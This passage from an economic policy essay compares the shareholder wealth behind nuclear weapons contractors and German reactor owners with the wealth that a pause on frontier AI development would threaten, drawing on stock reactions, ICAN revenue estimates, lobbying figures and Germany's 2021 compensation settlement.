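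Some arms-control agreements even brought contractors new work. The New START treaty limited how many warheads the United States could deploy but did not limit spending on them. To win Senate votes for the treaty in 2010, Barack Obama's administration promised more than $85 billion over ten years for the weapons laboratories and plants.

The end of the Cold War was a much greater threat. *Defense News Shocks, 1889–2015* uses press reports to reconstruct how much Americans expected their government to spend on defence, and treats the fall of the Berlin Wall as one of the few events that changed those expectations for many years ahead. After inflation, the Pentagon's spending on new equipment fell by more than half between the mid-1980s and the mid-1990s.

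Yet some shareholders did very well. General Dynamics, which built nuclear-armed submarines, sold many of its other businesses and gave much of the cash to its shareholders. Thousands of employees lost their jobs, but Jay Dial and Kevin Murphy calculated in a 1995 study that shareholders earned more than 550% in the three years from the start of 1991. The return looks so high partly because the shares had already fallen a long way. Even so, the company's experience supports Luria's point that owners can profit when a company stops building for growth that will not come.

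More recently, on 27 April 2018, the leaders of North and South Korea agreed to work towards removing nuclear weapons from the peninsula. The five largest American defence contractors lost about $10.2 billion in market value that day, according to Fortune (2018), or roughly 2%. General Dynamics fell furthest, by 3.8%. The agreement did not limit American nuclear weapons, so investors were presumably worried about sales of conventional arms and missile defences.

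Changes in government spending may matter more to investors than war or peace. The SAFE Finance Blog, from a research institute in Frankfurt, reports that shares in the largest arms companies beat their normal returns by about 10 percentage points in the week after Russia invaded Ukraine. They did not jump in the same way after Hamas attacked Israel in 2023, a difference the blog attributes to how governments responded. If that is right, a treaty that leaves military budgets unchanged should hardly affect share prices.

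### How much weapons makers earn from nuclear work

Most large weapons makers now get only a small part of their sales from nuclear weapons. The table gives ICAN's estimates for some of the main companies in 2025.

| Company | Examples of nuclear-weapons work | Income from it | Share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeywell | Running weapons plants and laboratories | $5.3 billion | 14.1% |
| Lockheed Martin | Trident submarine missiles | $4.5 billion | 6.0% |
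| Fluor | Helping to run weapons sites | $3.8 billion | 24.8% |
| Northrop Grumman | Sentinel land-based missiles | $3.2 billion | 7.6% |
| General Dynamics | Columbia-class submarines | $3.0 billion | 5.7% |
| Babcock | Supporting British submarines | $1.3 billion | 20.6% |
| RTX | Air-launched cruise missiles | $0.7 billion | 0.8% |
| Boeing | Bombers and older missiles | $0.6 billion | 0.7% |

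For site operators, these percentages probably overstate how much shareholders have at stake. Honeywell's $5.3 billion is far more than it could earn in fees, so the figure probably includes costs the government reimburses. Its $61.3 million fee for Kansas City was less than 0.2% of its total sales.

BWX Technologies may be the main exception. ICAN puts its nuclear-weapons income at $1.8 billion. That is probably closer to 56% of the company's sales than the 5.6% ICAN lists, which would imply total sales of about $32 billion, roughly ten times the actual figure. Its shareholders could lose a lot from disarmament, but the company is much smaller than Lockheed Martin or Boeing.

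Muñoz and Snyder found that large investors held $697 billion of shares in 25 companies that work on nuclear weapons. That figure includes the value of the companies' other businesses, such as Boeing's and Airbus's passenger aircraft. Across the 20 companies in ICAN's list, nuclear weapons bring in about 5% of sales. If nuclear weapons account for the same proportion of market value, they support about $33 billion of those investors' holdings. This is less than 1% of what Nvidia alone was worth on 23 November 2026. The estimate is crude and leaves out small shareholders, but even three times that amount would be less than 3% of Nvidia's value.

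A limit on nuclear weapons would threaten somewhat more wealth today than in the 1990s, because arms makers have more growth to protect. ICAN estimates that American spending on nuclear weapons rose by 22% in 2025. General Dynamics' arms sales rose by 8.1% to $33.6 billion in 2024, mainly because of two submarine programmes, according to SIPRI (2025), a Swedish institute that tracks the arms trade. One of them, the Columbia class, will carry nuclear missiles.

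### Companies that lobbied anyway

These companies were active in politics even though little of their market value depended on expected growth. In 1977 President Jimmy Carter cancelled the B-1, a bomber designed to carry nuclear weapons. Its manufacturer, Rockwell, had suppliers in 48 states, which gave most members of Congress a local reason to support the bomber. Congress kept paying for research and test flights, and Reagan revived the B-1 in 1981. Fear of the Soviet Union and the contracts both helped the program survive.

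The companies still spend heavily on lobbying. ICAN counts $134 million in the United States in 2025, including $17.7 million by Lockheed Martin and $17.3 million by General Dynamics. These sums cover all of the companies' lobbying, including on taxes and fighter jets. In Britain, nuclear-weapons companies had 226 meetings with senior officials that year. Airbus's chairman, René Obermann, publicly urged European countries to build more nuclear weapons, similar to those Airbus helps make for France.

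Arms makers have also worked with governments to bring more private capital into defence, according to Muñoz and Snyder. Several European banks and pension funds relaxed their restrictions on nuclear-weapons companies in 2025. In December the European Commission left nuclear weapons off its list of prohibited weapons for sustainable investment.

Shareholders may not be the main force behind this lobbying. Asset managers own 74% of Lockheed Martin, according to Phenomenal World (2026). Most of them also hold shares in its rivals and hundreds of unrelated companies, so they have little reason to campaign for one missile. The chief executive, James Taiclet, held 68,070 shares in May 2025, worth roughly $32 million, but his job and future pay also depend on winning contracts. Engineers, trade unions and members of Congress with a factory in their district have strong reasons to defend a weapons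 programme even if they own no shares.

The market value that a policy would destroy can therefore badly understate the opposition to it. AI companies, too, have employees, suppliers and political allies who would defend them for reasons other than the share price. Their founders and many of their employees also have far larger fortunes to protect than Taiclet does.

### Germany's payments to reactor owners

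Many nuclear power stations, by contrast, have private owners who sell electricity in an open market. A reactor can run for 40 years or more, so closing one early destroys years of expected income. When Germany closed its reactors early, the owners fought in court for almost a decade.

A 2002 German law let each reactor produce a fixed further amount of electricity before closing. In late 2010 a new government extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years. A few months later, after the Fukushima accident in Japan, it reversed the decision, shut eight reactors and set closing dates for the rest. RWE's share price fell by almost half in 2011, although losses on gas contracts and the euro crisis contributed.

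The owners sought about €19 billion in compensation. In 2016 Germany's constitutional court ruled that the phase-out was lawful but that the state owed them some compensation. This covered electricity they could no longer sell, though the 2002 law had promised they could produce it, and money they had spent on their plants relying on the 2010 extension. The court did not require the state to pay for the extra years of production that the extension had granted and the government then took back.

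After more litigation, the government agreed in 2021 to pay €2.43 billion, about 13% of what the owners had sought. Vattenfall, which belongs to the Swedish state, received €1.43 billion and RWE €880 million. E.ON and EnBW shared the rest. The last three reactors closed in April 2023, a few months late because of the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

The German reactor owners' capital gave them the money and legal grounds for a long fight, but they could not save their reactors. After Fukushima, most German voters wanted the reactors closed, and power companies could replace the lost electricity by building other kinds of power plants.

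AI companies could expect even less compensation under the German court's reasoning. No law has promised them the right to train more capable models, so they would have no equivalent of the 2002 allowances to claim for. They might recover some spending on equipment if a government had encouraged them to build it and then banned its use. They would have no obvious claim for their largest loss, the part of their share prices based on expected growth.

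### Secrecy and rivalry between states

Nuclear history shows that governments can develop a dangerous technology without creating much shareholder wealth, so restraint threatens few share prices. It is much harder to tell whether having so little shareholder wealth at stake made nuclear restraint easier.

The lack of private capital in nuclear weapons was partly a result of secrecy. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the US government ownership of all the material that could fuel a bomb and nearly all the plants that made it, largely to keep the technology from other countries. Congress let private companies own reactors in 1954 but kept weapons under government control. Secrecy also affected arms control by keeping voters from learning much about the weapons and making it harder for each side to check what the other was building.

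Rivalry between states is an even larger problem for the comparison, because it can drive an arms race without a stock market. The Soviet Union had no shareholders, but it had built about 40,000 warheads by 1986. Its generals, weapons designers and factory managers had their own reasons to want more, and its leaders feared the United States. State-controlled companies still build Russia's and China's weapons.

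The large cuts came when U.S.-Soviet relations improved in the late 1980s. The small amount of shareholder wealth at stake may have made the cuts easier for the United States, or it may have made no difference. We can't tell which, because no similar country faced the same rival but bought its warheads from fast-growing private companies.

Warheads and German nuclear power stations differ in more than private ownership, so comparing them does not show how much ownership matters. Power stations are not secret, and closing one does not leave a country weaker than a military rival. Germany could therefore close its reactors while France kept its own open. The United States would have found it much harder to give up its warheads while the Soviet Union kept building them, whoever owned the plants.

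AI involves both shareholder wealth that depends on growth and rivalry between states. A government could remove most of that wealth by taking over the frontier labs and paying contractors a fee to run them, as the US did at Hanford. Fewer shareholders would then lose money from a pause. But the armed forces might become the labs' main customer, and the officials in charge might want to race China even more than the shareholders did.
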